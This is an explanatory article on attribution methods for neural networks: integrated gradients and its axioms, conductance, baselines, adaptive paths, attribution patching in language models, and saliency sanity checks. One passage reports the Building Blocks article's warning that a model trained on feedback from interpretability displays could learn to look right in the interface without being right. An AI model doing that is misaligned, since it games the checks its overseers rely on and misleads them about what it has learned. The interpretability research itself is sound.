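Lerma and Lucas picture the product geometrically. With a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, a's attribution is the area under the path and b's is the area above it. A path can therefore divide the output in any proportion without turning back. In general, a unit's attribution is the same on every path only if its derivative doesn't depend on the other units, meaning it doesn't interact with them. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say integrated gradients lacks clarity because it depends on the path, though they otherwise treat it as complete.

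### The case for the straight path

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight path with axioms, properties that they thought any reasonable method should have. Besides completeness, the argument uses four:

- **Dummy:** a variable that the function ignores gets an attribution of zero.
- **Linearity:** the attributions to a weighted sum of two outputs are the weighted sum of the attributions to each.
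- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however they compute it.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two variables never changes the function, and the variables have equal baselines and equal actual values, they get equal attributions.

Their 2017 paper claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness and the first three of these, and that among path methods only the straight path also preserves symmetry. The first claim relied on a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a joint project. In that setting, higher demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share, but a class score can fall when a detector fires more strongly. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to class scores. Methods that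 use paths that double back satisfy the same axioms but fall outside the class Friedman described.

Their remedy is an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions whenever moving the variables towards their actual values can never lower the output. For functions with continuous derivatives, every method that satisfies all the axioms is an average over paths on which no variable reverses direction.

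If averages over several paths are allowed, the choice of method is open again, as the 2017 paper and *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) both acknowledged. The best-known alternative, the Shapley-Shubik method, raises the variables one at a time and averages over every possible order. For min(a, b) at a = 1 and b = 3, the straight path gives all the credit to a, because a is the smaller value at every point. Raising a first gives all the credit to b, and raising b first gives it all to a, so the average is ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection was stronger, since 528 channels would have 528! orders, and even one order takes 528 runs of the network.

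The symmetry axiom also does not rule out every path except the straight one. Lerma and Lucas observe that it restricts a path only when two variables have the same baseline and the same actual value. They construct a path that is straight in those cases and curved in all others, which still preserves symmetry as defined. They admit that this path is artificial and see no reason to use it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with another axiom in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). It requires attributions to stay the same when a variable is rescaled or shifted, as when a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Any two variables that differ from their baselines can then be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so symmetry applies to them as well. Among single paths that never turn back, only the straight one satisfies both axioms.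 The paper also proves several other characterizations from different sets of axioms.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers this agreement a point in favour of the straight path, but notes that each result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. How far the axioms determine the attribution also depends on the function. For the product ab at a = b = 1, any complete and symmetric method must give each unit ½. For the minimum of 1 and 3, symmetry does not constrain the attribution, which depends on whether one accepts averages over paths.

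### Paths through hidden layers

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the linear method in all its interfaces, but integrated gradients would be easy to substitute. The user would replace the gradient at mixed4d with its average along the straight line from zero activations to the observed ones. The sums over positions, channels and groups would work as before. The attributions of all units would then add up to the logit minus its value when the whole layer is zero, which would give the totals in the dog and cat example a definite scale. However, the intermediate activations on this line may not be ones that any photograph would produce.

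Conductance avoids this problem by keeping the straight path in the space of images. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define it as the part of integrated gradients that flows through a given hidden unit. For a unit y, with image x and baseline image x′,

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ dt

with both derivatives evaluated along the path. The sum runs over all pixels, which made the formula slow to compute in ordinary software. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the difficulty with a short proof. Move the sum inside the integral. Since ∂F/∂y doesn't depend on *i*, the sum applies only to

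Σᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

On the straight path, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate at which pixel *i* changes. By the chain rule, the whole expression is therefore dy/dt, the rate at which the unit's activation changes, which gives

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × dy/dt dt

This is the path attribution formula applied to the hidden layer. In practice, the computer brightens the image in steps and, at each step, multiplies the unit's derivative by the change in its activation since the previous step.

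However, the hidden layer's activations usually trace a curve as the image moves away from the baseline, and this path can divide the credit differently from a straight one. Suppose the image has a single brightness x that rises from 0 to 1, and the hidden layer has two units, a = x and b = ReLU(2x − 1). Unit b starts to fire only at half brightness, but both units end at 1. If the output is ab, the conductance of a is ¼ and that of b is ¾. A straight line between the same end points would give each unit ½.

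So conductance can violate symmetry at the hidden layer, even though its path through image space is straight. The two units play interchangeable roles in the output and have equal starting and final values, yet the one that becomes active later gets three times as much attribution. Dhamdhere and colleagues defend conductance as a natural decomposition of integrated gradients by the chain rule, and don't claim that axioms uniquely determine it.

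Lundstrom and colleagues note that activations can also rise and then fall as the image brightens. A unit might fire at half brightness and be silent on the actual photograph. If the unit raised the output as its activation rose and had no effect as its activation fell, its conductance would be positive. Activation times gradient would give it zero, which better suits an interface that shows what the network detected in the photograph.

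Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the measures on GoogLeNet, using the layers from mixed3a to mixed5b. For 100 ImageNet images, they switched off highly ranked filters one at a time and recorded the fall in the top class's logit. The correlation between this fall and the score was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. They argue that the test artificially favours activation times gradient, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient with a large step. This objection matters less for the Distill interfaces, since the article presents its numbers as estimates of a unit's effect on the output. A more serious limit is that the test covered only highly ranked filters, so the linear method's list would leave out any saturated filter to which that method gives zero.

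Conductance was better than activation times gradient at finding filters that are typical of a class. The researchers selected filters with each measure and trained small classifiers on them to tell five classes apart. With five filters, average accuracy over four such tasks was 69% for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient. With 20 filters, it was 88% and 84%. This is indirect evidence about attribution, because a filter can predict a class well even if the network did not rely on it for a particular photograph.

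Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrating gradients along a path hardly changed the attribution error in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They took the 10% of a layer's units whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, reset them to those values, and compared the actual change in the output with the sum of the units' attributions. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.5 for the path method and 255.3 for the gradient multiplied by the change in activation. The path method took 564 seconds and the simpler method took 14. The researchers warn against generalizing from this result because the simpler method is still vulnerable to saturation. DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those on a reference input and uses special rules for nonlinear layers, had a lower error of 145.7, but it is not implementation invariant.

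Implementation invariance matters less for attribution to hidden units. Two networks can compute the same function of the image with different hidden units, and no method could give those units matching attributions. Invariance can apply only to the calculation from the chosen layer to the output. Even then, conductance depends on the earlier layers, because they determine the path that the hidden activations follow.

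Lundstrom and colleagues found units responsible for one part of an image by summing conductance over only the pixels in that part. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they removed the 1% of units in a convolutional layer that ranked highest for the light on the right. The integrated gradients map shifted to the light on the left, and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. The shift is partly expected, since the same kind of attribution selected the units and produced the map. But the rise in confidence shows the value of path attribution when evidence is redundant, because a test based only on a fall in confidence would have classed these units as irrelevant. Dhamdhere and colleagues also used conductance on a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative, and *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies it to networks that rank search results.

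### The choice of baseline

Path attributions describe only the change from the path's starting point, or baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own. The second condition matters because someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that its "elephant" score is zero, and starting from that picture would mix the picture's features into the attributions.

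A black baseline meets both conditions, but like gradient times input, it gives black pixels no attribution, even if they belong to a blackbird that the network recognized by its colour. Averaging the attributions from a black and a white baseline avoids this. Expected gradients, another remedy, averages over baselines drawn from the training images. Completeness then takes a different form, in which the attributions add up to the output minus its average over the baselines. They therefore explain what distinguishes the image from typical images rather than from a black one.

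The baseline that performs better varies between datasets. In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues compared attribution maps with regions that people had marked as relevant. They scored the agreement from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance. On ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.655 with a black baseline and 0.689 with the average of two random baselines. On retinal scans, the black baseline scored higher, at 0.833 compared with 0.791 for random.

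In hidden layers after a ReLU, a unit with zero activation has not detected its feature. Lundstrom and colleagues gave this reason for setting units to zero in their removal experiments. It also supports the zero baseline implicit in activation times gradient. Conductance starts from the activations that the baseline image produces, and biases can make some of these positive even for a black image. The two methods can therefore disagree about a unit because their baselines differ, apart from any effect of the path.

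### Paths that adapt to the model or the image

Most later work has tried to make pixel maps less noisy by changing the path. Kapishnikov and colleagues traced some of the noise to the straight path. In one of their examples, the output hardly changed after the first 30% of the path, but the gradient remained large and pointed mostly in directions that the path did not take. The pixels' positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled at each step, but individual pixels still built up sizeable attributions because the gradients at different steps were similar.

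The paper demonstrates the problem with closed loops. A path from an image through two random points and back has a total attribution of zero, and if attribution did not depend on the path, every pixel would get zero too. Across 10,000 such loops, integrated gradients gave individual pixels nonzero values, which is direct evidence of path-dependence in real image classifiers. However, the paper reports only absolute squared errors, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is relative to ordinary attributions.

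Guided integrated gradients, their alternative, determines its path as it goes. At each step, it takes the pixels that have not yet reached their final values and changes only the tenth with the smallest derivatives. A pixel with a large derivative stays unchanged until the derivative shrinks or few other pixels remain. On the loops, this cut the squared error by a factor of three to six, depending on the network. An optional version forces the path back to the straight line at a fixed number of anchor points. The table shows how well each method's maps agreed with the human markings, with a black baseline for methods that need one.

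| Method | ImageNet photographs | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| **Edge detector** | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| **Plain gradient** | 0.634 | 0.801 |
| **Integrated gradients** | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| **Guided, no anchors** | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| **Guided, 20 anchors** | 0.696 | 0.863 |
| **Grad-CAM** | 0.761 | 0.837 |

The guided path helps on photographs, but without anchors it does worse than an edge detector on the scans. The photographs are a weak test of the straight path, since integrated gradients beats the edge detector by only 0.045. Agreement with human markings measures whether a map finds the object, but the network may have used something else. The researchers therefore also revealed only the highlighted regions and measured how quickly the network's confidence returned. For the same ImageNet network, integrated gradients scored 0.499, the guided version with 20 anchors 0.546 and Grad-CAM 0.739.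 Grad-CAM, which works on a hidden layer, did better in both ImageNet tests than any path method used alone.

With an adaptive path, the method is no longer linear in the output it explains. Each output has its own path, so the attributions to "Labrador retriever" minus those to "tiger cat" may not equal the attributions to the difference between the two logits. An interface that compares classes by subtraction, as in the dog and cat table, would need a separate calculation for each comparison.

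Other methods choose the path differently. Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and sharpens it. *IG2* (2024) builds its path step by step along steep gradients to stay away from saturated regions, whereas guided integrated gradients favors small gradients and treats large ones as a source of noise. Methods that keep every intermediate image realistic use a separate generative model to construct the path, so their attributions also depend on that model. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) avoids the extra model. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components of decreasing importance, to bring in the image's main structure before its details. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, object to input-space paths in general because such paths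 add up the network's raw response at single points, with no control over the level of detail.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight-line path and averages over baselines placed along it. This gives more weight to gradients near the actual image, which can reintroduce saturation. For 1 − ReLU(1 − a) at a = 2, baselines spread evenly between 0 and 2 give an attribution of only ¼, because half of them lie on the flat part of the function.

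*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) treats path attribution methods as different ways to divide each small change in the output among the inputs. In this view, integrated gradients roughly uses shares proportional to the gradient, and the IDGI method uses shares proportional to its square. Squaring reduces the influence of small gradients but also discards the sign of every gradient. For the function a − b at a = 2 and b = 1, integrated gradients gives 2 to a and −1 to b. Squared shares give ½ to each, so b appears to raise the output even though increasing b lowers it.

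## What the Building Blocks article says about the reliability of attribution

Olah and his co-authors call the displays in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* speculative, and they end the article with a section on whether users should trust them. They first question whether a neuron means the same thing in every image. Their earlier work gave them some evidence on this, because they had looked at images that activated each neuron to different degrees and generated varied images for the same neuron. Many of GoogLeNet's neurons seemed to match recognizable ideas, though others responded to a mixture. They also question whether attribution makes sense at all. On this they offer citations, an argument about the structure of networks and a report of their experience, but no tests of their own.

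### No settled method

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" says that attribution has no clear right answer so far, and that probably none of the existing answers is quite right. The work on path attribution supports this view, since its axioms single out the straight path only after someone has decided which methods and properties to allow.

The reliability of attribution remains an open question for later methods. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines AttnLRP, which extends layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers, the networks behind language models. The paper proves that AttnLRP's rules for products of two activations violate implementation invariance, so two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions.

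The Building Blocks of Interpretability also says that the exact attribution method doesn't matter for its purposes, because almost any other could be used instead. This is reasonable as a claim about design, since the displays only need a number for each unit. But if better attributions would improve the displays, as the article predicts, then wrong ones must make them worse, and a reader can't tell from the floppy-ear icon whether the number behind it is right.

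### The input-shift experiment

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that recent work had found many attribution techniques unreliable. For example, in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) changed how a network's input was encoded without changing anything the network computed, and some attributions still changed.

Their first network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 98.3% accuracy. It had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units, and its pixel values ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. The second network received the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0. It had the same weights as the first, and only the biases of its first layer differed. If a first-layer unit computes z = wᵀx + b, and m is the constant added to the input, the new bias is b − wᵀm. The unit then computes

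wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b = z

Every first-layer unit therefore has the same value as before, and so does everything after it. The gradient with respect to the pixels also stays the same.

Gradient times input can change when the input is shifted by a constant, even if the model's bias is adjusted to keep the score the same. Take a model with a single pixel, a weight of 3 and no bias. A pixel value of 0.2 gives a score of 0.6, and gradient times input is also 0.6. Subtracting 1 from the pixel and adding a bias of 3 leaves the score at 0.6, but gradient times input becomes 3 × −0.8 = −2.4.

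Kindermans and colleagues also tried non-uniform shifts, such as adding a checkerboard to every image. The table shows which attributions stayed the same. The gradient-based entries in the last column follow from the derivation above, which holds for any fixed shift.

| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradient** | Same | Same |
| **Guided backpropagation, PatternNet** | Same | Same |
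| **PatternAttribution** | Same | Same |
| **Integrated gradients, black baseline** | Same | Changed |
| **Integrated gradients, zero baseline** | Changed | Changed |
| **Gradient times input** | Changed | Changed |
| **Layer-wise relevance propagation** | Changed | Changed |

SmoothGrad changes whenever the method it averages changes. PatternAttribution is unaffected because it computes its baseline from how the inputs vary together with a unit's output, and adding a constant doesn't change that. Kindermans had also led the work that proposed PatternNet and PatternAttribution.

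In one demonstration, the researchers decided in advance that the attribution should show a hand-drawn cat. They solved for the shift that would make gradient times input equal to the cat, and limited the shift's size so that the digit stayed visible. The cat then appeared in the attributions for an ordinary digit under gradient times input, integrated gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation.

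The experiment shows that these attributions depend on what zero represents, which the user may not have considered. It is weaker evidence that the calculations are wrong. In the one-pixel example, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives 0.6 before the shift and −2.4 after it, and both results satisfy completeness. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so 0.6 is the attribution relative to black and −2.4 is the attribution relative to white. If the user shifts the baseline together with the images, integrated gradients gives the same result for any shift, including the checkerboard. The black baseline failed on the checkerboard because it was a uniformly dark image, whereas a black image looks like the checkerboard after the shift.

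The same question arises for GoogLeNet's pixels. Szegedy and colleagues subtract the mean colour from each image, so a pixel value of zero represents that mean colour, and gradient times input assigns zero attribution to any pixel of that colour.

The Distill interfaces, however, mostly avoid this problem. The shift leaves all hidden activations and the gradients with respect to them unchanged, so activation times gradient gives identical results in both networks. Adding 1 to every activation after a ReLU and correcting the next layer's biases would create a similar case inside the network and change the attributions. But this construction is artificial, because zero in an ordinary ReLU layer already means that the unit has not detected its feature.

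Passing the test also doesn't guarantee quality. Guided backpropagation passes it, but its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues later randomized a network's weights.

### Interactions between units

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" raises the more basic doubt that, if an output results from non-linear interactions between units, there may be no meaningful way to divide it among them. One symptom is path-dependence, where the division changes with the path taken from the baseline. The article suggests that interfaces could show users how path-dependent an attribution is, but none of its own displays does this.

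An interface could compute each attribution along several paths and draw the range. For the dog's-head detector ReLU(a + b − 1), which needs both a snout and an ear, each unit's range would run from 0 to 1, because the unit that rises last gets all the credit. That would warn the user not to rely much on the even split that the straight path gives. The display would be slow, because ten paths with 50 points each would take 500 backward passes for one output.

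The Building Blocks article raises a bigger concern, that path-dependence might dominate the attributions, so that the choice of path mattered more than anything the network had learned. It gives two reasons to think this does not happen, one based on how neighbouring layers are connected and the other on practical experience.

### Adjacent layers in GoogLeNet

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" argues that path-dependence is clearly not a concern between adjacent layers, because the mapping is simple and essentially linear. It allows for "technicalities about correlated inputs" but considers attribution reliable here. One such technicality is that two channels can have large, opposite attributions even though they always fire together.

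For a single convolution, the argument is nearly right. Before its ReLU, each unit is a weighted sum of activations plus a bias, so activation times gradient gives each input's exact contribution to that sum. The ReLU then introduces some path-dependence, as in ReLU(a + b − 1), which is a single layer. When the ReLU outputs zero, its gradient is also zero, so every input gets zero attribution, even one that suppressed the unit.

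But the layers named in the article, such as mixed3a and mixed4d, are not single convolutions. Each is an "inception" block, and most of its four branches have more than one step. These are the routes from mixed4c, which has 512 channels, to the 528 channels of mixed4d:

| Branch | Channels in mixed4d | Non-linear step inside the branch |
|---|---|---|
| **1×1 convolution** | 112 | None |
| **1×1, then 3×3 convolution** | 288 | ReLU on 144 intermediate channels |
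| **1×1, then 5×5 convolution** | 64 | ReLU on 32 intermediate channels |
| **Max pooling, then 1×1 convolution** | 64 | Max pooling |

All four branches also end in a ReLU, so 416 of the 528 channels have another non-linear step between the two named layers. A dog's-head detector in mixed4d could depend on an intermediate unit that fires only when snout and ear are both present, which is the kind of interaction the argument leaves out.

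The article's displays can also connect layers that are much farther apart. The longest route from mixed3a to mixed4d passes through ten convolutional layers and a separate max-pooling layer, so the mapping between them is not "essentially linear".

Still, the argument has some merit for neighbouring blocks. An active ReLU passes its input unchanged, so if the important intermediate units stay active, the two convolutions in a branch act as one linear map. There are also fewer points where the signal's path can change than between mixed4d and the logits, where the longest route has six more convolutions and another max-pooling layer. Experiments are needed to show how much these steps matter in practice.

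### Comparing attributions with interventions

The most direct test of an attribution is to change a hidden unit, rerun the network and see whether the output changes as predicted. Activation times gradient did well on this test when Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters from GoogLeNet, though they tested only highly ranked filters. Researchers have made larger comparisons in language models, where almost the same formula is called attribution patching.

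Nanda writes in *Attribution Patching* that he worked on the method at Anthropic with a team that included Chris Olah. The method approximates activation patching, which is slower. In activation patching, the researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with Mary as the giver. The model should continue the first with "Mary" and the second with "John". The researcher then copies one hidden activation from the first run into the second and measures how far the output moves towards "Mary".

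Each such measurement needs its own run. Attribution patching instead estimates all of them at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (activation in first run − activation in second run) × gradient in second run

If the replacement activation is zero, the formula estimates the change from removing the unit, so it gives activation times gradient with the sign reversed. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trace the first-order formula to papers from 2016 and 2017, which predate the Distill article.

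In the language model GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for most layers' outputs and for individual attention heads, which move information between words. They were bad for the first MLP layer, which processes each word separately, and for the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their outputs. Replacing the whole stream is a large change, and a linear approximation works best for small ones. This evidence comes from one model and one task, and Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses rather than confirm them.

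Kramár and colleagues tested it more systematically and found that it beat every other fast approximation they tried. But they also found that it can miss important components because of saturation or cancellation between routes. Suppose a unit raises the output by 10 along one route and lowers it by 9 along another, so that its true effect is 1. If the linear estimate for the second route is −9.9, an error of only 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

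GoogLeNet's ear detector may affect the same class along several routes, and these effects could easily cancel each other in the gradient. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates, so that the blocked routes cannot cancel the others.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, report much larger errors. They compared estimates with real interventions for 14 combinations of model and task. For each one, they took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. The errors ran from 7% to 69%. Some of their results also show what happens when another method replaces the linear one:

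| Model and task | Linear | Integrated gradients, 10 points | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2, choosing a name** | 18.1% | 3.3% | 54.7% |
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B, choosing a name** | 14.8% | 3.2% | 24.8% |
| **Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts** | 51.7% | 40.6% | 77.7% |
| **Pythia-410M, recalling facts** | 68.7% | 63.9% | 75.1% |

GIM is a recent gradient method designed for a different purpose, finding the important connections between components. In GPT-2, replacing the linear method with integrated gradients removes most of the error, while replacing it with GIM triples the error. An interface designer can easily change the method, but the choice matters a great deal to the user.

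The largest errors in the table need some caution. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so when only one component changes, it should give the exact effect if it uses enough points. Yet for Pythia-410M's name task, the error was about 17% with 10 points and between 18% and 19% with 35. Part of the measured error therefore probably doesn't come from the linear approximation. In the same model's fact-recall task, integrated gradients improves on the linear method by only about five percentage points, so non-linearity may account for much less than the full 69% error.

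The linear method's rankings were somewhat more accurate than its individual estimates. Zhang and Wang compared them with the true rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so the method ordered roughly 68% to 86% of pairs correctly. In GPT-2's name task, it identified 95% of the 20 most important heads. One head it missed ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4.

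Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the part of the network after the changed component. The curvature of the component's own activation function had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the whole network's response, and using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimates made them worse. This gives some indirect support to the claim about adjacent layers, because an attribution to the next layer passes through far less of the network than an attribution to the output.

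A related result seems encouraging for the Distill displays, which use activations measured after the ReLU. Correcting for curvature reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons measured before their activation function but by only 2–7% for neurons measured after it. Zhang and Wang take the small reduction as a sign that the network responds almost linearly to neurons measured after activation. It could also mean that the correction misses the remaining error.

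None of these figures carries over directly to GoogLeNet. It lacks the residual stream that gives every transformer layer a direct route to the output, but it also has no attention to saturate.

### Attribution near the output

The Building Blocks article also bases its confidence on experience, reporting that attribution to high-level features near the output was much more consistent than attribution to the input. It gives no measurements and does not define "consistent", which could mean agreement between paths, between methods or between similar photographs.

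The structure of GoogLeNet guarantees part of the claim that attribution is more consistent for high-level features than for pixels, because at mixed5b activation times gradient is exact and all paths give the same attributions to the logits. There are also reasons to expect attribution to pixels to be less reliable. Max pooling makes the gradient noisier, and the gradient passes through four max-pooling layers between the logits and the pixels in GoogLeNet, but only one between the logits and mixed4d. The input-shift experiment also supports this, since it changes some attributions to pixels and none to hidden units. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" had already argued that pixels are poor units for attribution because their meaning depends on their neighbours and changes with brightness or contrast.

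Between these two ends, reliability need not improve steadily. For the name task in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, Zhang and Wang estimated that linear attribution would be least reliable in layers 11 to 15, where the model does much of the relevant computation. Nanda's poor result for the first MLP layer is closer to the experience described in the Building Blocks article.

An attribution can also be consistent without being accurate. For example, a saturated unit's attribution can wrongly stay at zero through every small change.

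### Linearity by construction

In 2025, a team at Anthropic that included Shan Carter, one of the Distill authors, found a way to make the mapping between features linear over longer distances. Their attribution graphs show how features in a language model affect one another on a given prompt. The researchers replace the model's MLP layers with a large set of learned features and fix its attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on that prompt. In this modified model, one feature's effect on another, measured before the second feature's activation function, is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight, so activation times gradient gives the effect exactly.

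The drawback is that the graph describes a modified model. According to a blog post by Chugh, the learned features reproduced the original layers with a normalized error of 11.5% in an 18-layer model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Chugh also reports that about 61% of the paths from input to output, weighted by strength, ran entirely through features, up from 37% with an earlier design. The rest passed through at least one error term, which has no interpretation. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also cannot show why the model attended to one word rather than another, and a real intervention could change those patterns.

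Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, keep a model's original layers, hold fixed its attention patterns and how strongly each neuron fires, and compute how strongly components feed into one another. When they cut a component off from the later layers, the damage to the model's predictions closely followed these scores. Within layers, rank correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 for models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The scores measure a connection's strength but not its sign, so they support a weaker claim than an attribution for or against a class.

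Chen and colleagues also show that a component can contribute to an answer without being specific to it. On the name task, components in the first layer received a lot of credit, but they received about as much on control prompts that did not require working out the missing name, so they behaved more like a constant bias. Components already known to perform the task received much less credit on the control prompts. A user of the Distill displays could run a similar check by comparing the attributions for a photograph of a Labrador with those for the same scene without the dog.

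The Distill article's method also freezes the network by treating GoogLeNet as linear around one photograph. Multiplying activation by gradient gives each unit's exact contribution in this linear approximation. Errors appear when a user treats those contributions as predictions of what the real network would do if a unit were set to zero.

### Interfaces that do not mislead

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" says that the information its interfaces show should not lead users to false conclusions about the model. It compares this standard to a principle Jock Mackinlay proposed for data visualization, and acknowledges that its interfaces have room to improve.

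An interface can fail this standard even if all its numbers are correct. A user who sees a floppy-ear icon with a high attribution to "Labrador retriever" may conclude that the network would have given a different answer without the ear. That conclusion is false if a snout detector supplies enough evidence by itself. The interface could prevent this mistake by removing the ear detector, rerunning the remaining layers and showing the result beside the attribution. Doing this for six groups would take six short runs.

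Nanda, and Kramár and colleagues, recommend the same order of work, first using attribution to shortlist components and then checking the shortlist with interventions. The interventions catch components that attribution wrongly identifies as important. To check for important components that attribution missed, Kramár and colleagues also change random sets of components left off the shortlist, which puts a likely upper bound on the size of any missed effect.

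Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score that takes less computation. It divides the estimated error from curvature by the size of the attribution, and an interface could use it to flag doubtful numbers. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of the warnings were false alarms. The score would not work in GoogLeNet without changes, because it relies on second derivatives, and GoogLeNet is made of linear pieces from mixed4d to the logits, where second derivatives are zero. The score would therefore not flag even a saturated unit.

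"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also considers uses in which mistakes would have serious consequences. It suggests that people might one day train models by giving feedback on what an interface shows, and warns that a model could then learn to look right in the interface without being right. Kindermans and colleagues point out that anyone would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, whereas a similar error in an audio or language model might go unnoticed. Hidden layers present the same difficulty, because a wrong attribution to an ear detector looks just as plausible as a correct one. The Building Blocks article reports no study of whether users of its displays would notice such errors.

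## Randomizing weights and labels: the 2018 tests and their results

Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution methods by comparing maps across networks, because users can't judge a method by whether its maps seem sensible. They took a trained network, replaced some or all of its learned weights with random ones, and computed the map again for the same image. If a network with random weights gives the same map for an image of a bird as the trained network, the map can't be showing anything that the trained network learned about birds.

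"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests, each of which compares a method's maps for a trained network with its maps for a second network. In the weight randomization test, the second network has random numbers in place of the trained weights. In the label randomization test, it is trained on the same images with shuffled labels. These tests can rule a method out, but they can't show that it is good. A method that returned new random numbers each time would explain nothing about the network, but it would pass both tests because its maps would never match.

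### The methods under test

The tests covered plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad.

Guided backpropagation adds a condition to the way the gradient passes back through a ReLU. The ReLU must have been active in the forward pass, as usual, but the gradient itself must also be positive:

Rₗ = Rₗ₊₁ × 1[fₗ > 0] × 1[Rₗ₊₁ > 0]

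Here Rₗ₊₁ is the gradient arriving from the layer above, fₗ is the ReLU's activation, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose brightening a pixel by 1 raises two active hidden units by 1 each, which changes the logit by +2 through the first unit and −3 through the second. The true gradient is 2 − 3 = −1. Guided backpropagation discards the −3 and returns 2, so the pixel appears to support the class although brightening it would lower the score. Guided backpropagation maps look much cleaner than gradient maps, but they are generally not the gradient of the network's score.

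Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer. It first averages the gradient of the logit over all Z positions of each channel *k*, which gives the channel a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σₓ,ᵧ ∂S_c/∂a(x, y, k)

It then adds up the channels' activations at each position, using these weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

L(x, y) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × a(x, y, k))

Grad-CAM produces a coarse map, which software enlarges to the size of the image. Inception v3, the main network in the tests, is a successor to GoogLeNet and, like it, ends by averaging each channel and taking weighted sums of the averages. The gradient at its last convolutional layer is therefore the same at every position in a channel, so Grad-CAM's step of averaging the gradient has no effect. At that layer, Grad-CAM is the same as the Distill article's spatial attribution with negative values set to zero.

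Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. Grad-CAM provides the rough location, and guided backpropagation adds the fine detail. The product is zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero.

SmoothGrad averages the maps of N noisy copies of the image:

E_SG(x) = (1/N) × Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ)

where E is any attribution method and each gᵢ is random noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The averaging can change more than the map's graininess. The saturated function f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a) has a derivative of 0 at a = 1.1. With σ = 0.2, about 31% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the derivative is 1, so SmoothGrad returns about 0.31. The tests also included VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their average and so has no sign.

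### Randomizing the weights

In cascading randomization, Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights cumulatively, starting with the layer that produces the logits and adding one layer at a time until they reached the layer that receives the image. At each stage, they computed a new saliency map and compared it with the map from the intact network.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran this cascade on an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet. In 17 stages, it randomized the network's blocks of filters one at a time, including each block's weights, biases and the variables of batch normalization, which rescales activations. The new weights came from a normal distribution with its extremes cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

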